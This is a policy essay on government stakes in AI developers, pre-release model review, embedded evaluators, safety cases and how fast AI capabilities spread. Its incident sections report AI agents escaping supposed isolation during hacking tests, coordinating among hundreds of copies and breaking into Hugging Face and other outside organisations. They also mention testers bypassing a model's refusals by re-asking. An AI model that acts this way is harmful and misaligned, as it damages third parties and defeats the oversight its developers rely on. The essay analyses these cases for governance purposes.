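The evidence that public facilities break the rules more often than private ones is stronger than the evidence that regulators punish them less. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) said that public facilities were less likely to face "fines or other sanctions", but only the difference in fines is statistically clear. Konisky and Teodoro reply that their data cover nearly every facility, so the smaller gaps are real for this group. That addresses sampling error, but chance can still produce a small gap even in complete records.

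Unlike AI developers, these facilities are owned and run by governments, mostly local ones, so a federal or state regulator usually had no financial interest in them. The study therefore measures how hard it is to punish another government and doesn't test whether regulators protect their own government's investments. Its explanation is that public managers can appeal to politicians, and that a fine on a public hospital takes money from the same public that the regulator serves. The second reason hardly applies to a 5% stake, because a government that fined a developer $1 billion would collect the whole fine and lose about $50 million on its shares.

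Offshore drilling is a better test of whether revenue influences a regulator. Until 2010, the federal Minerals Management Service both collected billions of dollars a year from oil companies and regulated the safety of their rigs. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers that year, a presidential commission found that the agency had always had a financial incentive to promote drilling, which conflicted with its safety duties. The Interior Department split the agency into separate offices for revenue and safety. This is only one case, and the agency also lacked staff and expertise, but it shows that revenue can influence a regulator even when no official keeps any of the money.

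### General Motors, AIG and Intel

After the 2008 financial crisis, the government owned about 60% of General Motors and 92% of the insurer AIG. It sold its last shares in AIG in 2012 and in GM in 2013.

Government ownership of GM probably doesn't explain why the federal road-safety agency failed to investigate reports of airbags failing in some GM cars. The agency considered the reports in 2010, when the government was a shareholder, and did not open a formal investigation. But it had also declined to investigate in 2007, before the government owned any of GM. GM recalled the cars over a faulty ignition switch in February 2014, two months after the government sold its last shares. The fund that compensated victims accepted claims for 124 deaths.

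The Treasury's tax decisions are clearer evidence. American law normally limits how much a company can use its past losses to reduce its taxes after new owners take over. The Treasury announced that this limit would not apply to companies it rescued, which let GM keep about $45 billion in past losses. The exemption made the Treasury's shares more valuable but reduced future tax revenue. Elizabeth Warren had chaired the panel that oversaw the rescues for Congress, and in 2012 she and other former members called for an end to AIG's exemption.

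Both holdings gave the federal government a stronger financial interest than a small stake in a developer would. It owned most of each company, had spent public money on the rescues and wanted a good price when it sold. AIG is also a weak test of how federal ownership affects regulation, because states regulate most American insurance.

Intel is closer in size. Mallaby, citing the New York Times, says that Lutnick called technology executives, including Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and urged them to consider Intel for future chip orders. He might have made these calls without the stake, since the administration wants more chips made in the United States. But they show that a passive holding doesn't stop officials from promoting a company. For AI developers, they are better evidence of a risk of favouritism than of a risk of lax safety rules.

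### Would the government rescue a developer?

Warren was worried about bailouts before the talks about a government stake became public. On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for borrowing to buy AI chips. Altman said the next day that the company did not want government guarantees for its data centres. Later that month Warren wrote to the White House that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the government, leaving officials "no choice but to step in with public funds" (Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI* (2025)).

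In a letter to Altman in January, Warren (2026) tried to measure the danger. OpenAI had committed to about $1.4 trillion of spending over eight years. It forecast revenue of $100 billion in 2028 and $200 billion in 2030. If revenue then stayed at $200 billion, and even if it reached that level a year early, the company would fall short by

$1,400 billion − ($100 billion + 5 × $200 billion) = $300 billion

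This rough estimate leaves out about $90 billion of revenue forecast for 2026 and 2027, but also costs outside those commitments. OpenAI can also raise money from investors, who were reportedly considering a much higher valuation by the autumn. But Mukunda cites leaked accounts showing an operating loss of about $21 billion in 2025 on revenue of about $13 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that xAI had an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion in the same year.

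Warren's letters concern loans, guarantees and tax credits rather than shares. Quartz extends her concern to equity, arguing that a government with a stake would have a strong incentive to rescue a failing developer and to be lenient on safety in the meantime. Mukunda similarly sees the 5% offer as cheap insurance for OpenAI.

David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a bailout in November 2025. Quartz reports that he said the country had at least five major frontier developers and that "if one fails, others will take its place". That is a good reason not to save a single company. It would be less convincing if investors lost confidence in AI generally, because several developers and the lenders financing their data centres could then fail together.

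The government can rescue a company it doesn't own. It held no shares in GM or AIG before the financial crisis, and rescued them because it feared their collapse would hurt everyone else. A small stake also wouldn't justify a rescue financially. If the government gave OpenAI $100 billion to protect shares worth $42.6 billion, it would lose money even if the shares kept their full value.

A stake could matter more before a crisis, because lenders who expect a rescue will accept lower interest rates. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two privately owned mortgage companies, borrowed cheaply for decades because investors assumed the government would rescue them. A developer in the same position could afford to train larger models. If it later came close to default, officials reviewing its next model would know that a long delay might lead to a bailout.

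### Nationalisation and the public's share

Sacks also opposes public ownership, but for nearly the opposite reason. In June he joked that he could almost support the Sanders bill as a "stupidity tax" on chief executives who had frightened the public about AI. He then warned that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and give the state a system for surveillance, censorship and political control.

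This fear applies much more to the Sanders bill, which would give the government half the votes, than to a 5% stake with no board seat. But the government can also press a company in which it has no stake, as when the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic drop its limits on mass surveillance. With half the votes, it might have met less resistance. Warren's and Sacks's worries are compatible, because officials could be lenient about releasing a profitable model and still press its developer for surveillance tools.

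The main argument for a government stake is that AI could move income from workers to the people who own the technology. Mallaby notes that the richest 1% of Americans already own nearly a third of the country's wealth, while the poorer half own about 2.5%. Shares would let the public benefit as a developer's value rises, even before the developer makes taxable profits.

Supporters often point to the Alaska Permanent Fund, which Alaska created in 1976. The fund began paying dividends six years later and paid each resident $1,000 last year. A 5% stake in OpenAI, worth $62.5 billion, would give each American only about $9 a year if the fund holding it paid out 5% annually. Mallaby estimates that 5% of the 12 largest American AI companies, counted broadly enough to include Apple, would fund a one-time payment of just under $20,000 for each citizen under 18, which is substantial but would not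 replace a career's income.

### Fund designs that reduce the conflict

Alaska's fund avoids much of the conflict because it holds a broad mix of assets around the world, so refusing one drilling permit has little effect on the next dividend. The reported AI plan would instead fill a fund with shares in the developers whose models the government reviews. To diversify as Alaska's fund has, the AI fund would have to sell those shares gradually and buy other assets.

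OpenAI's published proposal is closer to this. It suggested that the fund could hold "diversified, long-term assets", including companies that use AI as well as those that build it (quoted in Thubron, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*). Norway's oil fund goes further and invests only abroad, so it seldom owns companies that its own government regulates. An American fund that invested only abroad would miss most of the gains from American AI.

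A fund that kept its shares in developers could place those shares with independent trustees. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York used this arrangement for the government's stake in AIG in 2009. Three trustees held the shares, nearly 80% of the company, partly to avoid conflicts with the Federal Reserve's work as a bank supervisor. Officials gave up control of the votes, but the public still stood to gain if AIG recovered. Jonathan Hillman, a guest on Patterson and Mallaby's podcast who has worked in three cabinet departments, suggests a fund with managers partly insulated from politics, though he adds that this "may be too much to ask".

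The fund would also need rules on when to sell. Trump raised the possibility of a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia in November 2026, but worried about insider-trading claims, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026). The same problem would arise with Anthropic now that its shares are publicly traded, because officials would know about a delayed release before other investors. Publishing a schedule of sales in advance would prevent the fund from using that knowledge.

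| Design | Remaining financial conflict | Control that officials give up |
|---|---|---|
| A department holds voting shares | Strongest, especially if it also regulates the company | None |
| Independent trustees hold voting shares | Weaker, but the public still profits from leniency | They can't direct the votes |
| A separate fund holds non-voting shares | Similar to the trustees | All votes |
| A diversified fund sells developers' shares | Small once it has sold most of them | All influence through ownership |
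| The review office holds a golden share with no income | None from the share | None over the listed acts |

Most of these designs reduce the conflict by taking shares or votes away from the officials who regulate developers. With a golden share, the government gives up income instead. It could combine the golden share with a diversified fund, so that citizens shared some of the gains while the office that reviewed models had a veto but no shares to protect. That office might still favour a politically friendly developer.

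## Risks that arise before release or after review

Officials who review a model before release see it only shortly before it leaves the company, even if the government holds a golden share. By then, the developer's staff may already have been using it for months. After the review, the developer can train the model further, connect it to new tools or run many more copies of it at once.

A model can do harm before it has any customers if it is connected to computers outside the company, as it may be during tests or internal work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late to catch harm during internal use and reveal little about the company's own precautions, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it benefits from this conclusion,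 but the incidents of 2026 support the argument.

### Break-ins during testing

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, could hack. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. In August METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

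The damage was small. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that nobody was hurt and that the economic harm was minimal. He runs a competitor and had no obvious reason to play down the damage. He also predicted that in 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents might cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but this prediction is much harder to check.

A 30-day review would have been under way on 11 July only if OpenAI had planned to give the model to partners by 10 August. Even then, officials would have been running their own tests and would have had no duty to monitor OpenAI's. They might have found that the model was good at hacking, which OpenAI was already trying to measure.

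Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally. Code from Mythos 5 ran on 15 outside systems.

A review tied to release might never cover the internal model. Mythos 5 is a better test of pre-release review because it shares its underlying model with Fable 5, whose safeguards the government helped examine before the June launch. Anthropic disclosed the break-ins seven weeks after that launch. The mistake was in how the company had set up its tests, which officials could not have seen from a working copy of the model. A review could still have helped indirectly if officials had recognised the model's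 hacking ability and asked, before the tests began, how Anthropic would keep them away from real networks.

### Changes after review

De Mooy points out that later training can change a model's behavior with very little computing power. A developer could therefore put a model through review in March and sell a noticeably different one under the same name in June.

New tools can matter as much as new training. A model that answers questions about a company's software becomes more dangerous once it can log in and change it. De Mooy also warns that important abilities increasingly come from several models working together. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, officials would have learned little about what 700 agents would do as a group by testing one alone. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators, said that researchers lack "good approaches" for overseeing such groups, according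 to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

Reviewing every update would delay repairs, such as the new filter that Anthropic trained for Fable 5. American medical-device law offers a partial solution. Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to get the Food and Drug Administration's approval for a plan of future changes, which they can then make without a new application. An AI developer could similarly agree on a set of tests to repeat after each update. The developer would return to the NSA only if the model's hacking score rose by more than an agreed amount, or if the update gave the model a kind of tool that the plan didn't cover. The American AI Security Act, which would require developers to resubmit models after substantial changes, would need a similar definition of "substantial" to be workable.

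### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers training as well as deployment. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) commits each company to controls that ensure its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

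An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent auditor or evaluator checks them again. A committee of independent directors receives reports from both and makes sure the company fixes any problems. If OpenAI had already had this system in July, the internal team should have tested whether the agents were isolated, and the auditor should have asked whether anyone would notice if they weren't.

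The accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, and leaves the companies to develop standards together. A company could therefore hire a lenient auditor and still keep its promise.

The administration has since set a timetable for the accord. At the December meeting that set the deadline for hiring auditors, the companies also agreed to form their internal teams by the end of the year, according to CNA. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and said they would aim to hold each board committee's first meeting by then.

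Courts may eventually give these promises legal weight. Arnold & Porter warn that voluntary commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign them. If an agent damaged a hospital's computers, the hospital's lawyers could ask why the developer had no outside auditor when its rivals did. California is already suing OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Lawsuits can address harm from any stage of a model's life, but only after the harm has happened.

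Officials have also asked for faster reporting. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump's new AI task force told developers in October to report incidents and warned that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The task force can't create a legal duty by itself, so enforcing the warning depends on the same outside powers as enforcing EO 14409.

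### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work within a company and have access similar to an employee's. In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer have them, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. He took the idea from bank regulators, who station examiners inside large banks.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, but the company can remove material such as customer data and some details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that if METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can complain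 publicly without revealing what was cut.

Altman had pledged that OpenAI would also offer "employee-like access". What it announced on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, was narrower. It signed agreements with four organisations, each with its own assignment:

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control during training, tests or internal use |
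| METR | Alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests would detect behaviour such as deception |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training |

Alignment means whether a model does what its developer intends. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. The Apollo Research and Transluce assignments at OpenAI cover much of what a release review misses. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit.

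But OpenAI decides much of what the assessors can see. Apollo's staff may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else contacts them, they must tell OpenAI before having a substantial conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no settled standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

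Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the assessments but concluded that they didn't meet Altman's pledge. That seems fair, because an engineer who is worried about a test will probably tell a colleague long before the concern appears in a document prepared for outsiders. OpenAI lets Apollo publicly explain the limits on its work, which is a useful protection because readers can then judge how much a clean report means.

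Evaluators at both companies can find problems and publish them, but neither company has announced that evaluators can stop a training run. Of the six gains, this arrangement provides information, mainly to the public. A government would still need another power to act on a report.

### Safety cases, audits and waiting periods

OpenAI has proposed that developers prepare a safety case before each frontier training run. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system will be safe enough in a particular setting. For a training run, it might list the ways an agent could access outside computers, show how staff would detect this, and name who could shut the run down.

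Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people. A regulator must accept the case before the operator can run the installation. An AI safety case would bind a developer in the same way only if somebody outside the company could reject it.

A safety case would also be harder to write before training, because nobody yet knows exactly what the model will be able to do. The company would have to predict the model's abilities and specify when staff would test those predictions during training. If the model turned out to be much better at hacking than expected, the company should pause training until it had revised the case.

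Safety cases can become a formality. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who wrote its safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

Illinois will require annual audits of frontier developers starting in 2028. Unlike the accord, these audits will be legally required. But the first will come almost a year and a half after the Hugging Face attack at the earliest, and a developer can train and release several models between audits. Audits are also better suited to checking whether a company keeps proper records and follows its own rules than to catching an agent in the middle of an attack. Congress could override the requirement before it takes effect by passing the Great American AI Act, which would exempt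 developers from state laws on model development.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed federal legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), it would require risk assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally, and would let the government block models that fail independent tests. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports risk reports but thinks an unwilling company could probably game any requirement lawmakers wrote.

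Anthropic has adopted a shorter waiting period of 14 days as an experiment. It also delayed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and safety, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. The delay sets Anthropic back in a close race. The waiting period would probably not have prevented the summer's break-ins, because it restricts research on the next model and the break-ins happened while companies were testing current ones.

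### Who pays, what stays secret and who does the work

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason not to upset the client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. Those auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories polluted less.

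The accord's signatories could copy the Gujarat scheme by paying into a common fund that assigned the auditors. It would probably work less well than in Gujarat, because very few organisations can audit a frontier developer and alignment is harder to measure than smoke. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a weaker safeguard, under which evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR, as a nonprofit, fits this description more easily than Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic also uses as an evaluator and with which it has had a joint business group since 2025.

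Trade secrets are a reasonable concern, because an evaluator may work for several rivals, as METR does at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic therefore normally withholds its model architecture, and METR keeps its team at Anthropic separate from its other researchers. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security reasons, to protect intellectual property or because sharing it isn't technically feasible. Government examiners would raise fewer worries about leaks to competitors, since federal employees can go to prison for disclosing trade secrets. However, CAISI would struggle to station a team at every developer on its current budget.

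The shortage of staff may be the hardest of these problems to solve. Two METR employees and Greenblatt investigated the Hugging Face attack on site, for a total of six days. If each worked eight hours a day, they had 144 hours for more than 70,000 messages and files:

70,000 / 144 ≈ 486 an hour, or about eight a minute

They had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs made a similar point about METR's team at Anthropic. He said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and that large banks get whole teams of examiners. Even those teams miss problems, as when JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion on derivatives trades in 2012 while dozens of federal examiners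 were working inside the bank.

### Could a board seat or consent right do the same work?

A director chosen by the government could join the board committee that the accord calls for, read the auditors' reports, and so learn about training and internal use, which a release review doesn't cover. But directors must generally keep company secrets, so the director would need the developer's consent to share them with the NSA. Directors also usually learn only what managers know, and OpenAI's managers didn't discover their agents' role in the July attack until a week after it ended.

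A consent right could do more if it covered the start of large training runs instead of releases. If the trigger were a published compute threshold, the government and the developer would both know in advance when permission was needed. The developer could submit a safety case with its request, and officials could refuse or set conditions.

The same right would work badly for daily tests and small updates, because officials would either delay routine work or approve it without examining it. They could instead approve a training run on condition that all hacking tests took place on closed networks. But OpenAI's agents were already supposed to be isolated in July, so the company would probably have promised that when it asked for permission. The condition would have helped only if someone had checked the isolation before the test began, which is a job for an engineer inside the company.

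## Capability diffusion and how long restrictions can work

Capability diffusion is the spread of an ability from the first model that has it to other developers, countries and users. It limits how long a government can usefully hold a model back, because the delay protects nobody once attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere. Other developers may reach the same ability within weeks, and some of them publish their models' weights, but an evaluator inside OpenAI can watch only what OpenAI does.

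### Six ways an ability spreads

A capability usually spreads fastest when a rival laboratory develops it independently. Frontier developers use similar chips, data and methods, so they often make the same kind of advance at about the same time. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses.

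An equity stake in one developer does not slow another. Classified benchmarks and pre-release review can cover a rival American developer only if it takes part. DiMolfetta reported that the NSA's deputy director did not say in August which companies had joined. People familiar with the plan told Politico that officials would review only the top products of American developers and exempt cheaper software, as Semafor noted.

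None of the four instruments covers foreign developers. American officials can test a Chinese model once it is public, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. CAISI concluded that the model probably had the strongest hacking ability of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the best closed American models.

Publishing a model's weights makes its capabilities available to everyone at once and removes most safeguards. When British testers gave DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, a set of hacking tasks, it occasionally refused, but they got past the refusals by asking a few more times. A pre-release review could cover an American developer's weights, but the August framework reportedly excludes open-weight models.

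A developer can also copy a closed model through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that many people in the industry believe Chinese laboratories made much of their recent progress this way, though several leading Chinese laboratories deny it. A trusted partner list can delay distillation as long as no partner shares its access.

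Someone who steals the weights has the original model and can strip out its safeguards. None of the four instruments prevents theft, and a review can slightly raise the risk if the government keeps its own copy.

Finally, better methods reduce the computing power needed to reproduce an ability. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. They measured how well models predict text, so the rate for hacking could be different. Amodei guessed in early 2025 that methods were improving about fourfold a year, which would halve the computing power needed every 6 months.

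The interval from Ho and colleagues is wide, but its width hardly matters over a few weeks. If a training run costs $100 million today, an equally good one would cost $82–93 million after 44 days and roughly $4–30 million after two years. Cheaper methods therefore do little to undermine a short delay, but they eventually let many more developers reproduce the capability, and no equity stake, review or partner list can stop this.

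### How far behind open models are

Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the closed model that an open one has caught up with and counting the time between the two releases. They disagree about what counts as catching up.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight model lagged the leading closed model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared models on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. This test favours open models, because it counts one as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of repeated estimates of the scores. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

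The true gap between open-weight and closed models may be even larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. Closed developers also keep some of their best models unreleased, so the comparison excludes them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability directly in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was 131 days older. On the 32-step simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was 204 days older. That is a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured through most of 2025.

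AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. The simulated attacks also have no active defenders, so they overstate what either model could do against a well-run bank. But this applies to both models, so it probably affects the gap between them less.

More recent measurements differ. An October result in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, based on GLM-5.3, puts the lag in hacking at 6 to 7 months. The lag in general ability is shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different combined index and measures the lag from the release of the first public closed model with at least the same score. When the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was released for download on 4 November, it matched a closed model released 64 days earlier. No open-weight model had passed Kimi K3.1 Pro by 3 December, so the lag had grown to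 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

These figures don't show a clear trend. Two of Epoch's general estimates put the lag at 3 months for 2023–2025 and 4 months for early 2026, but AISI found that the lag in hacking had narrowed. For a government worried about hacking, the most useful estimate of the lag seems to be 4 to 7 months (about 120 to 210 days).

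Rival closed models arrive sooner. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted that GPT-4 led the institute's index longer than any other model, but the median leader has lasted only about seven weeks. For example, GPT-5.4 Pro came out on 5 March 2026, and GPT-5.5 Pro overtook it 49 days later. Both are OpenAI models, so the seven-week figure partly reflects how often companies replace their own products.

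### Calculating the head start

The defenders' head start runs from the day they first get the model until the day anyone can get an equally capable one without being vetted. Suppose that a model is ready for release on day 0, when officials receive it instead. Let *R* be the length of the review and *P* the length of the partner stage. A rival releases an equal model on day *A*, an equal open-weight model appears on day *O*, and thieves get a working copy on day *T*. The head start is whichever of these comes first:

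H = min(R + P, A, O, T)

With a 30-day review and 14 days for partners, a rival on day 49, an open-weight model no earlier than day 120 and no theft, this gives

H = min(30 + 14, 49, 120) = 44 days

The planned release ends this head start five days before the rival arrives. Only officials have the model for the first 30 days, so software companies and hospitals get 14 days, unless officials pass on what they find during the review.

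| Case | Head start for officials | Head start for partners |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day review, 14-day partner stage | 44 days | 14 days |
| The same, but a rival releases an equal model on day 35 | 35 days | 5 days |
| The same, but thieves get the weights on day 10 | 10 days | None |
| 59-day partner stage, rival on day 49 | 49 days | 19 days |
| 59-day partner stage, and rivals wait too | 89 days | 59 days |
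| 150-day partner stage, rivals wait, open-weight model on day 120 | 120 days | 90 days |

The 59-day partner stage is roughly the minimum time needed to write and install repairs. A rival model released without review cuts the useful time to 19 days, so the partner stage is long enough only if other frontier developers also wait.

The row on theft is based on the worst case, in which the thief shares the model or sells access to it. A foreign intelligence agency would more likely keep the model for itself. Defenders would then lose their head start over that country but not over ordinary criminals.

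A median of 49 days also means that the next leader arrives sooner about half the time. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival is equally likely to arrive on any given day if none has yet. The chance that defenders are still ahead after *d* days is then

2^(−d/49)

| Planned delay | Chance that no rival has arrived by the end | Average head start |
|---|---|---|
| 44 days | 54% | 33 days |
| 89 days | 28% | 51 days |
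| 180 days | 8% | 65 days |

Quadrupling the delay from 44 to 180 days only doubles the average head start. Every extra day burdens the developer but benefits the public only if no equal model is available that day. Diffusion therefore weakens the case for long delays much more than the case for short ones.

The calculation is too pessimistic in some ways. The next model to lead the index often comes from the same company, and that company's American rivals may also be under review. Good filters on a rival's public service also limit attackers' access, so its release might not end the head start at all. But a rival model can also become dangerous without taking first place on a general index. AISI lists Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

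### What defenders can do in 44 days

Companies took a median of 43 days to patch critical flaws in 2025, up from 32 the year before, according to Verizon figures in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). If a fix were ready on the first day of a 44-day head start, only about half of companies would have installed it by the end. The share would be smaller in practice, because someone has to find the flaw and write the fix first.

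Models can also help attackers work backwards from a published fix to the flaw it repairs. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for Firefox, and it built working attacks from 8 of them without human help. It did the same for 8 of 21 patches to the core of Windows, without access to the source code.

Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. They succeeded for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Holding back the newest model does nothing against this kind of attack, because attackers don't need it. Browser makers can reduce the danger by shipping a fix as soon as its code becomes public, and hospitals can reduce it by installing the fix the same week.

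Some repairs take far longer than any plausible review. OpenAI and Anthropic are replacing the cryptography in their own systems. They had planned to take several years but now expect to finish in the first half of 2027, and they are withholding their methods in the meantime. The NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. If a bank needs a year to replace its encryption, a 44-day head start would be enough to warn it to begin but far too short for it to finish.

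### Copiers and independent developers

Delaying a model's public release slows only the competitors that need access to it. A laboratory that distils a closed model from its public service can't begin until the service opens. If distillation takes 120 days, a 44-day delay means the laboratory finishes 164 days after the planned release instead of 120. A laboratory that was due to develop the same ability independently by day 120 still finishes on time.

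Most laboratories probably do some of both, so the delay would push their models back by between 0 and 44 days. The lag of 120 to 210 days can't be used to narrow that range, because it is measured from public release whichever method a laboratory used.

While officials and partners have the model, the developer's staff can keep using it to build the next one, and copiers are still waiting for access. The developer loses revenue and whatever it would have learned from customers, but not research time. This partly answers the complaint that a delay at home only helps foreign rivals.

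### "Restrictions are futile because capabilities spread"

The argument runs as follows:

1. Other developers will reach the restricted ability whatever the government does to one company.
2. They will reach it soon.
3. A restriction that lasts only until then prevents no serious harm.
4. Restrictions are costly.
5. So governments should not restrict releases.

The first premise is plausible for hacking, because Mythos Preview's ability came from general progress rather than special training. OpenAI and Anthropic defend their cryptographic research similarly, arguing that laboratories outside the United States also do research and that early discovery gives defenders time. The premise is weaker for abilities that depend on something scarce. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons eighty years after the first test, largely because enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make. The closest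 equivalent in AI is a large supply of advanced chips, which a developer needs to train a frontier model but not to copy an existing model's weights.

How soon others catch up depends on who they are and on the model. Epoch AI's analysis of Mythos Preview combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and found that the model was around seven months ahead of trend. If closed models had stayed on that trend, they would have matched Mythos Preview in about November 2026. An open-weight model trailing the same trend by six or seven months would match it in mid-2027, more than a year after Anthropic announced it.

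That extrapolation may overestimate how long catching up takes. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken Claude Fable 5 by 4 November, 148 days after Fable 5's release. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, a close relative of Mythos Preview. But the index measures general ability, and Chinese models have recently lagged further in hacking. AISI warns that its measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps of April 2026. The gap could widen after an unusual advance and close again within months.

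The third premise is the weakest. If defenders repair hospital computers before criminals get the model, those hospitals are safer even though the criminals get it eventually. A government also learns what the model can do, and keeps that knowledge after rivals catch up. The premise is true only if defenders do nothing with the extra time, which is a real danger because many of them install patches slowly.

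Restrictions have drawbacks, including for defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted in the same article replied that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't. Delangue's argument works well for a software company with its own security engineers, but much less well for a hospital.

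The argument counts against an open-ended delay of a single developer, because rivals will probably make that delay useless within a few months, but it is not a reason to oppose every restriction. It also means that officials who want more time should justify it by naming the repairs they expect and estimating how long those will take.

### Would restraint hand the lead to China?

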